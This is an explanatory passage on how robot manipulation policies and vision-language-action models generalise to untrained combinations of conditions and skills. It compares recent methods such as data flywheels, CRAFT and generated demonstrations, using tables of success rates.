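Gao and colleagues conclude that combinations generally work best when at least one factor is purely visual, but their counts support this only weakly. Pairs that include table texture, the only purely visual factor of the five, succeeded in 23 of 36 cases, slightly less often than the other pairs, which succeeded in 36 of 54. Pairs with texture did better only when fork type is excluded, which hardly affected the movement because the forks were so similar. Without it, pairs with texture succeeded in 15 of 27 cases and the others in 12 of 27.

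The researchers suggest covering physical factors more thoroughly. In their kitchen, recording every pairing of fork position and table height would add nine combinations, or 90 demonstrations, to the L. That still takes far fewer demonstrations than the full grid, but the designer has to know which factors interact.

Using two arms makes the problem harder. Zhai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillVLA* that combining different single-arm movements can produce qualitatively different behaviour. For example, one hand may need to hold a jar still while the other turns the lid, and demonstrations of each movement alone do not show how the forces must balance.

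### Letting test results choose the next recording

A designer who does not know which factors interact can find out by testing. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, start with the diagonal, train a policy and test it across the grid. They then record demonstrations for a combination in a part of the grid where the policy does poorly, and repeat. For picking and placing objects with four textures and four shapes, they recorded demonstrations for seven of the 16 combinations, the same number as an L covers.

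The procedure for planning new recordings assumes that two opposite corners of a rectangle in the grid are enough to cover the other two. This is a stronger assumption than additive energies, which would require three corners, but the next round of tests can expose any mistakes it causes.

The researchers give an example where the assumption fails. A lamp on the left that points right lights the object, and so does a lamp on the right that points left. Recombining these positions and directions can give a lamp on the left that points left, which leaves the object in the dark. They recommend checking that factors combine before relying on the assumption.

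Xiao and colleagues report that their method needs a fifth to a tenth as many demonstrations as training on data clustered around typical conditions. The saving was smaller when compared with data spread almost evenly over the grid, with the method needing between a quarter and a half as many. Testing is also time-consuming because trying every combination of object, position and angle five times would take 1,920 trials per round. The researchers cut this to 120 by sampling the objects.

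### New combinations of learned skills

In the kitchen experiments, the task stayed the same while the conditions changed. Gao and colleagues also briefly tested whether the robot could combine conditions with a new task, taking the fork out of the container. The robot had demonstrations of this task only under the base conditions, and it failed under the others.

Newer work tests this kind of recombination with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) define a skill as an operation together with its object or target, such as "pick up the wine bottle" or "place on the stove". They tested four published models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The models had trained on six pick-and-place tasks, and the researchers combined the same skills into five new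 ones.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New combinations | Did a familiar task with the same object | Did a familiar task with the same target | Completed no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 38.1% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 33.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 31.3% |

The last four columns describe the attempts at new combinations, and the few remaining attempts completed some other familiar task.

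A lack of connections between the skills can't explain all these failures. In the familiar tasks, the bottle and the bowl both go on top of the cabinet, and the bowl also goes on the plate. The cabinet and the bowl therefore connect the bottle to the plate, so an additive rule could predict that pair. Yet π0 put the bottle on the plate in only 6% of attempts, and GR00T N1.7 never did.

*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) reports a similar gap. On the original tasks, π0.5 succeeded 94.0% of the time and GR00T N1.7 94.6%. Across four kinds of compositional test, they averaged 39.0% and 13.0%, respectively. One of the four, "unseen object", may involve more than combination shift, but excluding it lowers the averages to 35.5% and 8.0%.

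### Does the robot ignore the instruction?

Yang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a *vision shortcut*, in which the model infers the task from the camera image instead of the instruction. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 picked up the bottle but put it on the rack, as in a familiar task.

The LIBERO results suggest that the models use at least part of the instruction. All the familiar tasks start from the same scene, so the first image doesn't show which one to perform. A model that ignored the words would often do something unrelated, but this happened in at most 2% of attempts. Most of the wrong tasks matched half of the instruction.

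Once the robot is holding something, a model could have learned to continue from the image alone, because in training a gripped bottle always went to the cabinet or the rack. This explanation fits π0.5 and π0-FAST, which usually moved the right object to the wrong place when they failed. It fits π0 less well, because π0 more often moved the wrong object to the right place, so its mistake came before it picked anything up. π0 may have matched the new instruction to the most similar familiar one.

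In a more direct test, the researchers kept the image fixed and changed the colour named in the instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning on another task, π0.5 predicted nearly the same movements regardless of the colour named. The researchers say their evidence is consistent with a vision shortcut, but they do not rule out other causes.

### Training on changed instructions

The CRAFT method pairs a recorded image with an instruction for a combination that nobody has demonstrated. For example, the image might show the robot carrying a blue cube to the blue plate, while the new instruction names the green plate. No recording shows the right movement from this position. Other recordings show the robot placing a green cube on the green plate, but copying those movements would not work because the arm starts from a different place.

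CRAFT therefore divides the information that controls the movement into two parts. The *skill representation* comes from the image and the instruction, and should identify the current skill, such as "place on the green plate". The *state representation* comes from the image alone and describes the situation. Training has three additional goals:

1. **Make skills reusable.** Replacing a skill representation with one from another demonstration of the same skill should give a better prediction than using one from a different skill.
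2. **Respond when the current skill changes.** The model combines the skill representation for "blue cube, green plate" with the state from a real recording of placing a cube on the green plate. Its prediction must match the movement in that recording.
3. **Ignore changes that matter only later.** While the robot is still picking up the blue cube, changing the plate in the instruction should not affect its movement.

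If $i$ is the image with the changed instruction and $r$ is the real recording, the penalty for the second goal is

$$\big\lVert v(z_r^{\text{state}}, \tilde{z}_i^{\text{skill}}) - u_r \big\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the model's prediction and $u_r$ is the training target from the recorded movement. (The formula leaves out the random noise from which the model generates movements.)

Yang and colleagues tested CRAFT on two simulated tasks. In the first, the robot places one of four coloured cubes on one of four coloured plates. In the second, it chooses one of two cubes and one of two plates, then presses one of two buttons. The demonstrations included only same-colour combinations, which is the diagonal pattern. A policy could therefore fit every demonstration by putting each cube on the plate of its own colour and ignoring the plate named in the instruction.

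The table shows success on the new combinations. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the whole model. The second row gives the best of three fine-tuning methods. CAG-VA amplifies the instruction's effect on the predicted movement. Skill composition trains the model on separate skills and runs them in sequence.

| Method | Pick and place: π0.5 / π0 / GR00T N1.7 | Pick, place and press: π0.5 / π0 / GR00T N1.7 |
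|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.4% / 2.8% / 1.1% | 0.7% / 0.3% / 1.1% |
| Best of three ordinary methods | 46.3% / 3.0% / 2.6% | 15.4% / 1.5% / 1.1% |
| CAG-VA | 66.5% / 6.8% / 4.9% | 21.8% / 1.1% / 2.1% |
| Skill composition | 25.7% / 12.7% / 13.1% | 5.8% / 0.3% / 2.0% |
| CRAFT | 84.2% / 64.3% / 72.1% | 62.6% / 40.7% / 31.9% |

A robot that always picked up the right cube and then chose a plate at random would succeed 25% of the time on the first task. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse, although it succeeded on at least 97% of the familiar combinations. CRAFT succeeded on at least 94% of the familiar combinations.

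The second and third goals worked much better together. On the first task, π0.5 scored 14.7% on new combinations when trained without the third goal, and 0.4% when trained without the second.

On a real robot with 80 demonstrations, CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 trials with new combinations, and ordinary fine-tuning in 9 of 60. With familiar combinations, each method succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The simulated figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the new combinations to choose which version of each trained model to report. They did this for every method, so it is unlikely to explain CRAFT's large lead.

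CRAFT assumes that the operations always come in the same order and that later steps do not affect the current movement. Physical interaction can break the second assumption. For example, a robot may need to grip a mug differently to hang it on a hook than to stand it on a shelf. Training for the third goal would then make the robot ignore useful information.

In *SkillNet*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encourage reuse by arranging skills in a hierarchy according to their mechanics and the roles of the objects involved, so that similar skills activate similar parts of the network. They report improvements of 16.0% with no demonstrations of the new tasks and 23.9% with a few, in simulation and on real robots. Their tests also cover unseen behaviours, so these gains do not measure combination shift alone.

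### Generating the missing demonstrations

Another option is to create artificial demonstrations for the missing combinations. In *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, Peng, Lu and Peng (2026) generate movements for new combinations and train on the ones that succeed. This raised π0.5's success rate from 35.5% to 88.2% on one set of new LIBERO combinations and from 46.6% to 95.6% on another.

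These scores are higher than CRAFT's, but the tasks differ and neither paper compares the two methods directly. Generation also removes the combination shift, whereas CRAFT trains on the new instructions but never on a complete demonstration of a new combination.

The choice may depend on how easily the designer can produce and check new attempts. A simulator can run thousands of attempts and detect which ones succeed, and each success shows a grip that works for the new combination. CRAFT needs no new attempts, but it can only reuse movements from existing recordings. If a combination needs a grip that nobody has recorded, someone has to demonstrate or generate it.
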